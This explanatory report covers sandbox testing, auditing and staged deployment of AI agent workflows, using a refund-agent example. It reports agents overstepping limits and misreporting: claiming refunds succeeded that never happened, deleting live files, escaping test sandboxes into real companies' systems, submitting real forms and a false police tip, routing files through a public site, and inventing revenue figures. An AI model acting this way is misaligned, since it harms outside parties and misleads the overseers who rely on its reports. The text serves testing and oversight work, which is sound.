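# Verifying AI workflows before and after deployment: sandbox tests, log audits, staged release and monitoring

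## What sandbox, audit and deploy means

Many organisations now give AI models repeatable tasks, such as answering customers, preparing insurance approvals and updating personnel records. An AI workflow is one such task, together with the prompts, tools, data and human steps around the model. The model may only draft text for a person to use, or it may be an agent, meaning it uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as looking up an order, changing a record and sending a payment.

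"Sandbox, audit and deploy" is a short name for the process many of these organisations use to decide whether to trust a workflow with real cases. They first run the workflow on dummy data (invented, masked or copied records) in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot affect real systems, people or records. Then they audit the runs, checking whether the results are right and how the workflow reached them. If the audit satisfies them, they release the workflow and keep monitoring it.

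### Why a look at the output is not enough

A wrong AI output often looks exactly like a right one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program judged each run by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task called for, regardless of what the agent wrote. Retail agents failed in 895 of 4,029 runs, and in 47% of those failures the closing message claimed success. That is roughly one retail conversation in ten. One airline agent confirmed a $686 refund that the database had no record of. The agents ran on models from around the end of 2025, and newer models have overtaken them, so the rate may well be lower today. But unlike a crash or a refusal, which customers and staff notice straight away, a false confirmation goes unnoticed until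 the refund fails to arrive.

More recently, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OfficePrism*, gave agents 420 office tasks, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. A run passed only if both the reply and the database were right. Across 124 combinations of model and software, the pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, so even the best combination still failed nearly a quarter of the tasks.

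Written work can hide the same fault. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) asked agents to summarise the files in a directory. Although 86% of runs produced something, only half of all runs opened the records the summary was supposed to cover. Most of the ten models were small or old, and the best current ones would probably do better. Still, a reader can't tell from a tidy summary whether the agent opened the files.

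When a workflow takes actions, people may have no time to read anything before it does damage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an AI coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The article relies on the developer's own Reddit post. He says the agent reported the mistake promptly and accurately, but the files had already been deleted.

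The running example in this report is an invented retailer whose agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and pays or refuses. A wrong decision, whether to pay or to refuse, costs the retailer $50 on average, so each percentage point of error means 100 wrong decisions and $5,000 in losses a month. Hardly any of this loss is visible in the agent's messages, because it sends the same polite note whether a refusal is right or wrong.

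### The three steps

Each step takes in different material and answers a different question.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox test | The workflow as it would run live, dummy data, and a test oracle (whatever decides whether an output is correct) | A result and a trace for every run | Does the workflow get the right result on cases chosen in advance? |
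| Audit | The traces, and the workflow's prompts, rules and code | A list of faults with their likely causes, and a decision to fix, release or stop | Did it get there in an acceptable way, for reasons likely to hold on other cases? |
| Deployment with monitoring | Live cases, limits on what the workflow may do, and a way to undo the release | Real outcomes, corrections and alarms | Does it work on real cases, and does it go on working? |

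A trace records one run in order: the inputs, the model's stated reasoning, each tool call and its result, and the final output. For the refund agent, the sandbox might hold a copy of the order database with the names masked, a fake payment service, and a few hundred made-up requests for which the retailer's staff know the right answers. The audit might reveal a run in which the agent paid a refund that was due without checking who was asking for it. On release, the agent might decide only small refunds at first, while staff approve the rest.

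AI workflows need both tests and audits, because each can miss failures that the other catches. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) records such failures among voice agents on simulated phone calls. A conversation can sound successful even though the change the caller asked for was never made, or was made to the wrong card, and only a check of the database catches this. Someone also has to read the trace, because the database doesn't show whether the agent gave away protected information on the way to a correct result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines the two checks in a sample refund test in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The test checks the database for a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and the trace for an identity check and a payment of no more than $100.

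Logs from the live system can also supply new tests. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises companies to log what a live system does, send doubtful or costly cases to experts, and add the experts' judgements to the tests. For example, a refund that goes wrong can become a dummy case in the next round of testing.

### Where the sequence comes from

The sandbox, audit and deploy sequence appears to have no single author, and no standard seems to define all of it. It describes common practice, and its parts are used in many places under different names.

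The best evidence of that practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Some teams let their agents read production systems but never change them. Others had agents make changes in a sandbox and applied rule-based checks before anything reached production. Several released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes would do less harm and an expert was nearby.

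Individual companies describe similar arrangements. The agents in *AURA* (2026), a system for diagnosing and improving recommender systems, have read-only access to the company's data and test code changes on a sandboxed copy, and a named person is responsible for every change that ships. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how the bank Nubank numbers the versions of its prompts, evaluates them offline and then rolls them out progressively. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to AI workflows on the code-hosting platform, a workflow starts in report-only mode and gets permission to write to the live system only in the last stage. In Australia, *Statement 35* of the government's technical standard for AI similarly requires agencies to verify that the entire system is ready before production and to roll it out in phases.

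Most organisations may not carry out all three steps with care, and doing all three is probably much rarer than doing any one of them. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate AI products, twelve practitioners described informal "vibe checks", in which they simply push a system to see what breaks. OpenAI conceded in November 2025 that there were no settled procedures yet for testing a company's own workflows.

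The individual steps are old. Software teams have long tested new releases in a staging environment, a near-copy of the live system, before giving them to customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the later history. Developers began "shifting left", or moving quality checks earlier in the work. By 2008 the field was converging on DevOps, which treats writing and running software as one continuous job, with automated tests and monitoring throughout. MLOps later brought automated monitoring to machine-learning systems, and firms have since proposed LLMOps and AgentOps for generative models and agents. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that an organisation can build a sandbox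 for agents from ordinary firewall rules and network separation, and that "we've been doing this for decades."

She is right about how the sandbox is contained, but what happens inside it is less familiar. Rao and colleagues caution that the inherited tools provide only a small part of the measures that advanced AI systems need.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with what the programmer expects. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain why this method fails for agents.

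A language model generates text with an element of chance, so an agent may approve a refund request on one run and refuse an identical request on the next. Programmers try to remove similar unpredictability from ordinary software, where it appears as "flaky" tests that pass on some runs and fail on others, but it is normal in an agent. One correct decision on a dummy request is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable, so testers run each case several times.

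Several different outputs may also be acceptable. The refund agent can explain a refusal in any number of ways, and some complaints have more than one fair resolution. A test that demands one exact answer will fail good work, and a test that accepts anything plausible will pass bad work. Even a carefully written test can run into this. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. (Whether an airline would count that as a success is another matter, and a real company would have to settle it before it could write the test.)

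When something fails partway through a run, an agent tends to carry on, whereas a conventional program will often stop and report the error. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent (2026)* describes a run where the task was to update an existing incident record. The agent's search for the record failed, so it assumed the record didn't exist and created a new one. Agents then successfully updated the personnel case, sent the email, made the calendar entry and linked the help article, but all for the wrong incident. A reviewer who looked only at those later steps would have found nothing wrong.

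Some mid-run errors can't be repaired. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent moving a database that deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. Symptoms can also appear long after their cause. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that shows only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. A check of the final output may reveal that something went wrong, but someone has to work back through the trace to learn what.

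### Evaluating a model and verifying a workflow

Model evaluations, including the test scores that AI developers publish, measure what a model can do in general, but they don't settle whether it is fit for a given job. Verifying a workflow means finding out whether a particular model, with the prompts, tools, records and people around it, does a particular job well enough in its actual setting. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between "frontier evals", with which its researchers measure how a model performs across different fields, and "contextual evals", which test performance within one product or internal process. Anthropic points out that testing an agent also tests the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

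Results depend heavily on the test environment. In the customer-service runs that Advani examined, false claims of success made up 47% of failures in retail and 3% in telecom. One likely reason is that the simulated telecom customers could check whether a fix had worked, but only one setting allowed this, so the cause remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues ran the same office tasks with two interfaces, one that showed the agent every tool at once and one that made it search for them. Of the 50 pairings of model and software tested both ways, 30 scored higher with search and 19 scored lower.

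Rankings of models can also change between test environments. Kozachek and Srivastava compared ten models in a bare sandbox and in four realistic public-service settings with budgets, staffing tables and procedures. Ranking the models by how often they produced something gave a similar order in both environments, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. For whether a model read the records before acting, the correlation was 0.19. This second measure was crude in the bare sandbox, which had only two files to read. Any environment without the organisation's records has the same limitation, because it cannot show which model will use them.

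A stronger model also doesn't always make a workflow better. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break agents whose prompts and tests had been built around an older one, so some teams kept the old model running alongside its replacement. The refund retailer can use public scores to draw up a shortlist, but it needs to test the whole workflow to find out whether the agent will apply the retailer's own rule on opened electronics using its actual order database. It needs to repeat that test whenever it changes the model.

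## Testing a workflow on dummy data

To test a workflow before release, an organisation needs a place where mistakes do no harm, tools that behave like the real ones, records to work on, and a way to tell whether each result is right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public example close to what the refund retailer needs. Its invented online shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, a written returns policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change records. A second AI model plays the customer. The design is still worth copying, though the published scores are long out of date.

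### Building the sandbox

The retailer starts by giving the refund agent its own machine or container (a walled-off part of a machine with its own files) and blocking all network traffic except to the test systems. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands on the host computer, and 103 of those had some form of such isolation (sandboxing). The study did not record whether the sandboxing worked.

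The agent also needs separate credentials, meaning passwords and access keys that work only in the sandbox. If somebody misconfigures the network rules and the agent reaches the live payment service, a test key produces an error message, whereas a copied production key lets the agent make a real payment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, treats narrow permissions and limited credentials as part of an agent's basic design. The test account should have the same permissions that the agent will have after release, because an agent with extra permissions may pass the test by using access it won't have in production.

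Next, the retailer replaces the tools that affect the outside world, such as the payment service and the email system, with stand-ins that programmers call test doubles. A stub returns a fixed answer to every call, while a fake is a simple working version that keeps its own records. The refund agent needs a fake payment service, because a stub that always returns "payment accepted" would hide a duplicate payment, while a fake would record both payments in its ledger.

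A test double should enforce exactly the rules that the real tool enforces. In *τ-bench*, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. Other rules, such as the baggage allowances in the benchmark's airline version, appear only in the written policy, and the agent has to apply them itself. If the retailer's fake payment service rejected late refunds but the real one paid them, the agent could pass the test and then lose the retailer money by issuing late refunds after deployment. The double should also keep the real tool's name and description, since the model uses both to choose a tool.

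The AI model is the only part of the workflow that should stay real in these tests. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, imagines an update that makes an agent search the web every time somebody types "Hello". The ordinary tests all still pass because they replace the model with a script and test only the code around it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how scripted models let developers repeat a test exactly and trace faults in the surrounding code more quickly. But a script cannot show how the real model would decide a refund.

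Developers seem to put most of their testing effort into the predictable parts of an AI agent. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the effort went to components such as tools and workflow code, and less than 5% to the part where the model plans. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests, although a small change in a prompt's wording can change what an agent does.

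Even the surrounding code is often poorly tested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, planted small faults in the code that handles model output in ten widely used agent systems, then ran each project's own tests. On average the tests detected 34% of the faults, ranging from 4% for the worst project to 71% for the best. The retailer can check its own tests the same way, for example by deliberately breaking the code that passes the refund amount to the payment service and seeing whether any test fails.

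### Choosing the data

The retailer can fill the sandbox with four kinds of data, which differ in how much they expose real customers and in what they leave out.

| Data | Privacy risk | Realism | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Very low | Limited to what the writer thought of | Messy records and unexpected combinations |
| Masked copies of real records | Moderate, because details left in may identify someone | High for the structure of the records | Links between records that the masking broke |
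| Replayed past cases | High, because customers put personal details in their messages | High for what customers ask | New kinds of request, and replies to questions that nobody asked at the time |
| Deliberately hard or hostile cases | Very low if invented | Low as a picture of normal work | Everyday errors, and attacks that nobody on the team imagined |

Invented records are the easiest to start with, but they usually lack the irregularities of real data. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank for money-laundering risk. It missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Test records containing only unaccented names would not have exposed the fault.

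Masked copies of real data keep more of its errors and inconsistencies. Even with the names removed, a postcode, a delivery date and an unusual purchase may be enough to identify a customer. Masking can also make the data less useful as a test. If the retailer replaces every address with the same dummy address, the agent can no longer spot five accounts claiming refunds from one house, or it may flag every customer as a fraudster. Copying also helps when the workflow produces data rather than decisions. GitLab's *Data Team CI Jobs* describes an automatic job that clones, runs and tests the data models affected by a change, and is meant to match how they run in production.

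When the retailer replays past cases, it can compare the agent's decisions with those its staff made. Staff make mistakes too, so an experienced person should check the old decisions before anyone treats them as correct. The recordings also contain no replies to questions the original employee didn't ask. If the agent asks for a photo of the damage and the employee did not, the retailer needs a simulated customer to continue from there.

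Hostile cases include messages that try to override the agent's instructions (prompt injection), requests for another customer's data, and claims that a manager has already approved the refund. Dai and colleagues found tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only 8 of the 157 projects they studied.

The retailer will probably want all four kinds, but it should report the results for each separately, because a combined score depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose the agent gets 98% of ordinary cases right and 70% of hostile ones. It would score 84% on a test set split evenly between the two, but nearly 98% on live requests if only one in a hundred is hostile.

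### Writing the cases and defining success

The refund policy is the best source of test cases. Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two for every rule, one where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect and reject a violation. When a rule includes a number, they add cases just either side of the threshold. If the retailer allows returns within 30 days, the test set needs requests on days 29, 30 and 31. Staff also tend to discover at thresholds that they disagree about the rule, such as whether day 1 begins at dispatch or delivery, and it is better to find that out before an agent has decided thousands of requests.

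An AI model can draft the test cases, but somebody has to check what it left out. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, scenarios generated from a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented customer types. The structured method's lead over simply asking a model for scenarios was too small to rule out chance. Even the structured method left more than half of the requirements untested, so the retailer should check its cases against the policy rule by rule.

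Before running any of the cases, the retailer should write down what the records should look like after each one. Otherwise, a confident explanation from the agent can make a doubtful decision look reasonable. For an ordinary refund, the expected state might be one payment of $54 to the original card, the order marked as refunded, and no other record changed. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it the test would miss an agent that pays the right customer and also edits somebody else's order.

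One *τ-bench* case shows how much thought designing a test case can take. The simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her hidden instructions tell her to ask how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more. However the conversation goes, the agent passes only if the final database shows the bottle returned and no other change, and its replies include both $54.04 and $41.64.

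For each run, the software resets the database, starts the agent, saves the trace and compares the final records with the expected ones. Without the reset, a refund left on the order by an earlier run may make the next run fail even if the agent did nothing wrong.

Some failures will be caused by faults in the test. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail cases more than 40 times and checked every case with a low or zero success rate for ambiguous instructions. For example, if the instructions didn't state a customer's preference between two payment methods, the customer's answer might vary from run to run and lead to different final records.

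### When there is no single right answer

The *τ-bench* method works because its designers removed every ambiguity, but real refund requests contain many. Software engineers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of judging outputs that have no single right answer. Huo and colleagues add that the acceptable responses can depend on who is asking.

Checking only the final state avoids much of the problem, because the agent's wording and the steps it takes don't affect whether it passes. But this check misses bad behaviour along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still pass.

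The retailer can catch many such breaches by checking properties that must hold in every run. Total refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid, money must go back only to the original payment method, and an identity check must come before any payment. A program can check the first two from the records and the third from the trace. None of these checks requires knowing the right decision, so the retailer can run them on thousands of generated requests. Their weakness is that an agent that refuses every request would pass all three.

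Another method, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, uses pairs of inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way. The tester may not know whether a complaint deserves a refund, but does know that rewording it politely should not change the decision. Changing only the delivery date, from 10 days ago to 60, should turn an approval into a refusal. If the customer returns two identical shirts instead of one, the refund should double. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies such relations to agents' actions as well as their words. An agent can still pass by making the same mistake twice, such as refusing both the polite and rude versions of a valid claim, so paired tests work best alongside cases with known answers.

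None of these methods can show whether a refusal was tactful or an explanation was clear, so the retailer needs a person or a model to judge this.

### Breaking things on purpose

Live systems fail in ways that a sandbox doesn't, so testers can use fault injection, which means causing such failures deliberately to see how the workflow copes. They can start with single tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample tests for this. One simulates a search service going down, to check that the tool returns a useful error. Another simulates a service refusing requests because it has had too many, to check that the tool tries again. These tests cover only the tool, so the retailer also needs to inject faults while the whole agent is working.

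| Fault | Acceptable response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service pays, then times out before replying | Check whether the payment went through before trying again | A second payment |
| The refund policy file is missing | Pass the case to staff | A decision based on a guessed policy |
| The order search returns an error | Try again, then pass the case to staff | Telling the customer that the order doesn't exist |
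| The delivery-date field has a new name | Pass the case to staff | Approving a late return because no date was found |

The timeout is probably the most valuable of the four, because trying again, the obvious response, is harmful. The failed search resembles the earlier incident-record case, where an agent took a failed search to mean that no record existed and created a new one.

Developers appear to write few tests for security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. According to Huo and colleagues, only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects target these requirements rather than whether the software performs its function, and most of those tests concern security. The 7–8% figure comes from *Tangent* (2026), a study of testing practices by Rangeet Pan, Tyler Stennett and colleagues. Pan is also one of Huo's two co-authors on the article that quotes it.

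Dai and colleagues found tests aimed at security or safety in 60.5% of their projects. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of projects, while the 7–8% is a share of tests. A project with a thousand tests, one of them about security, counts in full towards the 60.5% and adds almost nothing to the 7–8%. Many projects seem to have some security tests, but few seem to have many. Both studies cover public code, and companies' private test suites may be better or worse.

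### Repeated runs and pass^k

Running each case several times shows how consistent the agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same case, averaged over the cases. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several drafts and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit refund decisions, because each customer gets only one.

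If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is nearly 100%. The same agent can therefore look mediocre or flawless depending on which measure its supplier quotes.

To estimate pass^k for one case, a tester runs it n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain no failure:

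pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a case succeeds in 9 runs out of 10, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. With either method, an estimate from ten runs of one case is very rough, so testers should average it over many cases.

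The 66% figure also assumes that every case is equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds on 95 cases out of 100 and always fails on the other five, its average and its pass^8 are both 95%. An agent with a 95% average can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 66% to 95%.

Real agents tend to fall somewhere in between. In Yao and colleagues' retail tests, the model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs. If the cases had been equally hard and the runs independent, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results across runs. In the rest, the model always succeeded or always failed. Failures were similarly concentrated in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), where models had to return hazard codes for seven chemical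 substances. One model failed on only one substance, and another on only three.

Running the same test case several times helps find the cause of a failure. If the agent fails the same refund case eight times out of eight, the retailer should look for a missing rule, a bad record or a mistake in the test. If it fails three times out of eight, the policy may be ambiguous, or the agent may be taking a shortcut that only sometimes works.

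Runs of the same case can also affect one another or be affected by the same conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a common prompt template and the state of a cache (stored results that later runs reuse) among the possible causes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the assumption that runs are independent against actual runs and found systematic violations. Eight runs on one afternoon share a model version, a server load and perhaps a cache, so they may agree more than eight runs spread over a month would. The retailer can reduce the problem by clearing caches and testing on different days.

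The retailer's losses depend on the single-run success rate for the real mix of requests, not on pass^8. At 95%, the agent gets 500 of the 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, which costs $25,000 whether the errors recur on the same kinds of request or are scattered at random.

Repeated runs also don't count as extra cases. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as separate evidence gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 7.3. With more runs, the retailer learns more about the same 20 requests but nothing about other requests. It has to calculate separately how many different cases it needs.

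Keeping the results for each case also helps when the workflow changes. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls were surely chance, but a retailer that looked only at the average would not know to check them.

### Careem's four checks

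Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing, food-delivery and payments company, uses a sandbox in its daily work. Its five-person data warehouse team had more than 100 requests open at once and over 5,000 active data-processing jobs. Much of the team's work is writing data models, which here means database queries that turn raw records into tables, such as daily revenue by city.

The team first let Claude write the queries and had engineers review them. According to dbt Labs' *From prompt to PR*, a summary of a conference talk by Careem staff, this failed because engineers still had to run each query in their heads to check whether it was right.

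Careem now has an agent build and run every change in a sandbox, where it must pass four automatic checks before an engineer sees it:

1. The query compiles, meaning the database can interpret it and the tables and columns it refers to exist.
2. The data passes tests of uniqueness, range and relationships. For example, no trip appears twice, no fare is negative, and every trip belongs to a known customer.
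3. The job runs in Airflow, the software that schedules Careem's data jobs, using a schedule file that the system generates automatically.
4. The lineage is intact in OpenMetadata, a catalogue of where each table's data comes from and which other tables depend on it.

In this illustrative example, each change an agent makes must pass four checks. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. An engineer reviews only changes that have passed all four. The agent's account can read production data but not alter it, its test tables go into a separate area of the database, and each run gets temporary computing power.

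A query can pass all four checks and still calculate the wrong thing. It may compile, run on time and produce plausible revenue figures that include cancelled trips. *From prompt to PR* (Pathan and Srivastava, 2026), the recorded version of the talk, describes how Careem's agent has to ask about definitions and filters before it writes anything, because "revenue" could otherwise mean three different things. In effect, the requester's answers supply part of the test oracle.

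Pathan and Srivastava report that new metrics now take hours rather than two to three weeks, and that serious incidents have fallen close to zero. They give no incident counts or comparison group, and a company is unlikely to dwell on its failures in a talk at a software supplier's conference. It is also unclear how widely the framework is used. According to the talk's summary, 45% of new data models have an "ai-generated" tag, but the framework accounts for about 90% of new models. The summary doesn't explain the difference. The account of why the first attempt failed is probably the most reliable part, since the company had no obvious reason to invent it.

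The read-only account stops the agent from damaging live records, but the agent can still read the personal details in them. The refund retailer's agent reads messages from strangers who may be trying to extract other customers' data, so the retailer should not give its test agent any access to live records.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

1. Build the sandbox with no route to live systems, test-only credentials, a masked order database, and fake payment and email services that keep records. Use the same model, prompts and permissions that the agent will have on release.
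2. Write 300 cases: 120 ordinary requests, 90 built from the policy's rules and thresholds, 60 past disputes with personal details removed, and 30 hostile messages. Have two experienced employees agree on the expected final records for each.
3. List the properties that must hold in every run, such as no refund above the amount paid and no payment before an identity check. Write 50 paired requests to test whether rewording changes the decision.
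4. Run each of the 300 cases eight times, resetting the database each time and spreading the runs over several days. That makes 2,400 runs.
5. Repeat 40 of the ordinary cases with injected faults, including a payment that goes through but times out.
6. Report the single-run success rate and pass^8 separately for each group of cases, and list every case that failed at least once.
7. Treat any payment to the wrong person, or any double payment, as a reason to stop and fix the workflow, however good the average is. After the fix, run all the cases again, including those that passed.

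## Where sandbox tests fail

A sandbox test can do real damage if the workflow reaches live systems. Even a contained test can give misleading results if the dummy customers and records differ too much from real ones. Making the sandbox more realistic reduces the second problem but can worsen the first, because it becomes harder for an agent or a person to notice that a test has reached a live system.

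### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI laboratories began publishing accounts of tests that went wrong. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI models taking a hacking test that July escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which it groups into three incidents, a model had entered the systems of real organisations without permission. The tests were exercises in which the model attacks a made-up company to find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything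 was simulated and the model had no internet access. But the machines were online because Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other, and neither knew. One made-up company also shared its name with a real website.

Four of the six runs reached the same real company, where the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's security checks removed it. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

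The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since April. Staff began looking on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until then it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something as rare as six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of opening any of the six.

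That rate is weak evidence about other workflows, because these prompts told the model to break into something, and no retailer would ask a refund agent to do that.

### How much the model contributed

Anthropic's first account mostly blamed the set-up. A model told it is offline has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that was more critical of the models. This assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which staff had found in August among transcripts the first search missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

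The reassessment found that the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original traces and changed the information they received. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful package, mostly carried on when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

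Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The researchers tried adding several things to the model's trace.

| Addition to the trace | Reruns in which the model went on using the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
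| A forceful instruction forbidding access | 0% |

These figures come from one older model in one situation, and they include runs in which the model only read pages or data. Still, they are useful to anyone who writes test instructions, because an explicit prohibition stopped the model completely, while more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

In the July account, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. When researchers used the same method to rerun that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion, because a single trace of good behaviour may be luck, just as a single correct refund decision may be.

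The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, and a more cautious model would have done less harm in an open one. An organisation that buys its models can fix its own network today, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix the model.

### Forms, tips and spreadsheets

Models have also acted outside the test environment during ordinary office tasks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Sometimes the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents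 go rogue* reported that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

A similar mistake occurred without a broken form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to stop before the final submission. The model submitted several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page.

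On 18 July the same small model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. It was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. The tip claimed the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

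Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police department's spam filter had caught it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The police agree that their safeguards limited the harm, but call the delay unacceptable. They have a point, since the spam filter was theirs and had nothing to do with the test.

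OpenAI has reported a comparable workaround, summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together but couldn't open one another's files, partly because of a faulty configuration. They shared the spreadsheet by uploading it to a public website. OpenAI repaired the configuration and later switched off live internet access during training.

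The companies took between ten days and about seven months to discover the incidents for which they have given dates.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters outside systems during a hacking test | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Claude sends the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
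| An OpenAI model adds unrelated instructions to its own work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| An OpenAI model uses exposed access keys, then invents the revenue figures it was looking for | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |

These are only the incidents the companies found and chose to publish, so the typical delay could be longer or shorter. But a retailer with fewer engineers and no dedicated monitoring team shouldn't assume it would do better.

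### Replit and PocketOS

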